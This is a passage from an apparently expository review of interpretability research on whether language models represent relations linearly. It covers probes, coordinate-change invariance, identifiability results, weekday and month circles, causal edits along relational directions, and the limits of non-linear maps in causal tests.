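| A, second coordinate reversed | (0.6, −1) | 1.2 | trumpet | guitar |
| A, first coordinate reversed | (−0.6, 1) | −1.2 | guitar | trumpet |

The second coordinate matches the targets exactly, so the probe gives it a weight of 1 and the first coordinate a weight of 0. The probe's output matches the model's for all four musicians, but it depends entirely on the second coordinate, which the model does not use. With more musicians of the same kind, the probe would also pass a test on held-out subjects and score higher than every shuffle, because the information is in the hidden state. Only the edits in the last two rows show that the probe and the model use different coordinates.

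Analysing the probe does not show whether the model uses linear relations. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to recognise which relation a sentence expresses, using the outputs of attention heads just before the model produces the second of two names. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, the probes were right about 90 per cent of the time in four models. Accuracy fell to about 65 per cent when the probes could use only what the heads took from the first name, which means that much of the information about the relation came from other words.

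Popovič and Färber then divided each probe's score among the attention heads and the words of the sentence. For a sentence about a bridge, words such as "crosses the river" contributed most to the probe's choice of the relation "crosses". They point out that this explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation. They did not edit any hidden states, and they call their evidence correlational.

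### What a change of coordinates preserves

A model can make the same predictions with many different sets of vectors. Suppose we replace every final hidden state h by Mh, where M is an invertible matrix, and every unembedding u by (M⁻¹)ᵀu. The dot products between hidden states and unembeddings stay the same, so the predictions do too. A relation's matrix W becomes MWM⁻¹, so an affine relation remains affine and a constant offset remains constant. But a rotation usually doesn't remain a rotation, since M can stretch a circle into an ellipse.

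M can change cosines and lengths a great deal. Take two word pairs with the offsets (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their cosine is 0.92, and each has a length of 1.02. If M multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the offsets become (1, 2) and (1, −2), with a cosine of −0.6 and a length of 2.24. The offsets no longer look similar, although the model's predictions have not changed. The average cosine between offsets therefore depends partly on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

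A non-linear change to a representation can leave a linear map unable to recover any of a relation. Let a be 1 for trumpeters and −1 for guitarists, and let c be 1 for Americans and −1 for everyone else, with all four combinations equally common. In the vector (a, c), the first coordinate gives the instrument. Replacing this vector with (ac, c) loses no information, because multiplying the two new coordinates gives a again. But a is uncorrelated with both of them, so the best linear fit explains none of its variance. A model whose later layers multiply the two coordinates would still name every instrument correctly.

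### Models that make the same predictions

Marconato and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of non-linear change is impossible for the final hidden state. As in the argument by Jiang and colleagues, the dot product of the final hidden state f(x) with the difference between two unembeddings gives the log ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Two models with the same next-token probabilities agree on these ratios for every text x. If the unembedding differences span the whole space, the ratios determine f(x) through linear equations, so each model's final hidden state is a linear function of the other's.

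Marconato and colleagues call a question q linear if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text s,

f(s followed by q) = A f(s) + a

In one of their examples, s is "All roads lead to Rome" and q is "What is the written language?" Their theorem covers models with different numbers of dimensions and doesn't require the differences to span the whole space. It states that a question is linear in both models or in neither if three conditions hold.

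1. The models have the same vocabulary and give the same next-token probabilities for every text.
2. The map uses only components of f(s) that affect the next-token probabilities.
3. The map has to predict only components of the later hidden state that affect them.

The probe in the musician example violates the condition on f(s). Another model could scramble the second coordinate without changing any prediction, and the probe would then fail.

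Real models meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. Marconato and colleagues explain that two models would have the same probabilities if both matched the distribution of their training text exactly, but a limited number of dimensions may prevent an exact match. Models of this form also give some probability to every text, including texts that never occur. The definition of a linear question is exact too, but even the best probes that Valer and colleagues trained on a model's probabilities had a divergence of 0.02.

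The theorem also applies only to the final hidden state. Most studies of relations take the subject's vector from a middle layer, where a non-linear change is possible as long as later layers undo it. The theorem also doesn't predict which questions are linear or explain why. Marconato and colleagues note that even strings of random characters could satisfy such definitions.

The guarantee is weaker for constant offsets. Offsets that are parallel in one model must be parallel in an equivalent model only within the components that affect the output. Large distortions in the other components would hide parallel offsets in plots of the directions in which vectors vary most, yet such plots often show them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that something else, such as the training method or the architecture, favours some of the equivalent models over others.

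The theorem also limits what linearity at the last layer can show about computation. If its conditions hold, the next-token probabilities alone determine whether a question is linear. Two models could compute the same probabilities by entirely different steps, and the question would still be linear in both or in neither.

### When the linear test fails

A linear test can fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. GPT-J names the right CEO for dozens of companies, so it must have the information. The estimation method may have missed a linear pattern, as the Jacobian map did for tense in Llama. The vector may come from the wrong token or layer. The information may be encoded non-linearly, like the instrument in (ac, c). The subject's vector may also only identify the company, while later weights supply the name, much as in the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained with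 frozen random embeddings.

Popovič and Färber suggest another possibility, that if a model represents several relations between the same two names along overlapping directions, a linear probe may confuse them even though the model can still select the right object. When they increased the number of relations to 16, the F1 score in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.40 for "part of" to 0.99 for stars and their constellations. Precision was lower for relations with many different objects, and when the subject and object tended to be connected in several ways in Wikidata. Their data can't distinguish overlapping directions from other explanations, such as the model itself having trouble recognising the vaguer relations.

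### What the weekday circle shows

The circles that Engels and colleagues found for weekdays and months are evidence against the idea that every feature is a single direction. They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two parts that are independent (like latitude and longitude) or never active together (like breeds of dog). The weekday circle comes close to meeting this definition, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

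A circular representation of the days of the week is compatible with linear maps, because "the day after" is a rotation of the circle and a rotation is a linear map. A matrix with two rows can extract both coordinates of the circle from a hidden state, and Engels and colleagues used such a matrix to find it. They describe the circles as linear because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and as non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

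Their experiments also distinguish having a circle from using it. They gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations of day and number. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 correctly, about as many as guessing would get.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues moved the hidden state at "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. Later layers therefore use the position on the circle.

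*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding numbers rather than by rotating the circle. When asked what month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. The addition takes place at the last token of the prompt, around layer 18 of 32. A linear probe finds the circle of input months at the month's own token, but at the last token a circle for the answer appears reliably only from layers 22 to 25.

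Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by moving part of the hidden state between prompts. When they inserted the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across such addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases and never answered with a month. Even when the model had answered a question about months wrongly, inserting its state into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time, so the error often came after the addition.

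Since the months form a circle both at the input and in the late layers, a rotation should predict the answer's vector from the input's fairly well. The circle at the input also affects the answer, but the model doesn't compute the answer by rotating. So even when editing a representation shows that the model uses it, the simplest map from input to output may not describe the steps in between.

### Edits along relational directions

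Few studies of relations have included such tests. Linear maps do best on morphology, but Xia and Kalita did not edit hidden states when they studied it. They relied on the earlier finding that faithful maps tend to allow successful edits.

Sakata and colleagues did test edits, and their results are the clearest evidence that a linear map can recover information the model makes little use of. In Llama 3.1 8B, a map estimated on one domain, such as places, could often identify parents in another, such as organisms. But edits based on a map from another domain succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. Using one map for all domains and levels reduced accuracy only slightly but lowered the causality score from 0.56 to 0.36. Some of the information that identifies a parent therefore seems to have little influence on the model's answer.

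Sakata and colleagues also tested whether an edit has consistent consequences. If Tokyo were in France instead of Japan, it would also be in Western Europe and Europe. They edited only the direct parent of a place and tested the higher levels separately. After they changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia.

Across all edits that should have changed a place's country, region and continent, the new answer scored higher than the old one in 30 per cent of cases for the country, 56 per cent for the region and 63 per cent for the continent. Higher levels that should have stayed the same did so in about 85 per cent of cases. These results suggest that the directions belong to a wider structure that the model uses. But the continent changed more often than the country, so some edits seem to have moved a city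 to Europe without moving it to France. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the change passes from one level to the next.

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tests relations such as synonymy and broader terms with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Adding a relation's directions tests whether they are enough to produce the relation's effect, and removing them tests whether the model needs them. Both edits had strong effects in Llama 3.1 but weaker and less stable effects in smaller models. Removing directions had little effect for broader terms and more for narrower ones, which suggests that the model has other ways to recognise broader terms.

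The effect of a direction can also depend on the prompt. In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) gave three small models pairs of facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", then asked about one of the people. The models had to get these facts from the prompt rather than from training. Shu found a direction that indicates whether the two people's colours match. It was much the same whichever person the question was about, and it carried over to new names.

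After removing the component along this direction, Shu put back a version estimated from other names. This restored the original preference between the two answers better than adding the reversed direction or a random one of the same length, so the models use this direction. But in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same vector at the same strength favoured the correct person's colour in one kind of prompt and worked against it in another. An edit that succeeds with one wording is weak evidence that the direction has the same function in all prompts.

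### Why the maps in causal tests need limits

A common causal test checks whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this test becomes uninformative if the edits can use non-linear maps, even though such maps may seem sensible if some information is non-linear.

1. Run the network on two prompts and record a hidden state from each.
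2. Transform both with an invertible map φ, chosen so that certain coordinates should hold one variable of the algorithm.
3. Replace those coordinates in the first vector with the ones from the second.
4. Reverse the transformation and let the network finish.
5. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then for any algorithm that solves the task, some φ passes this test perfectly. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always give different hidden states, and that some hidden state at each layer leads to each possible output. They also assume that the network solves the task and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

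A flexible enough φ can carry out the algorithm itself. It can recover the input from the hidden state, compute the variable and, after the replacement, produce a hidden state that leads to the required output. It then makes no difference how the network itself computes the answer.

The theorem states only that such a φ exists, not that one can learn it from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues did learn such maps in experiments. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights passed the test perfectly on new examples, although they can't do the task. With linear maps, a 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect score only when fully trained.

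Restricting φ to linear maps keeps the test informative, but researchers then have to assume that the model represents the variable linearly. If the test fails, the algorithm may be wrong or the variable may be non-linear. Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to resolve this problem. They compare it to the older debate about how powerful a probe should be, which led to the control tasks. Feucht and colleagues used linear subspaces in their tests of arithmetic, and the edits by Hernandez and colleagues and by Sakata and colleagues are also linear, so the objection to unrestricted maps doesn't apply to them.

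### From reading a fact to storing it

Even a successful edit in a middle layer tells us little about how the weights store a fact. Rohweder and colleagues point out that earlier layers may use the name to look up facts non-linearly and write them into the hidden state, and later layers may then select the relevant one. If so, the map describes the last part of the process, and the weights could store facts in a quite different form.

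The choice of relations also makes it hard to generalize. For example, the hierarchies that Sakata and colleagues edited include no subjects with several objects. To support a claim about relations in general, researchers would have to choose relations regardless of how well linear maps work on them, and run the same edits on all of them.
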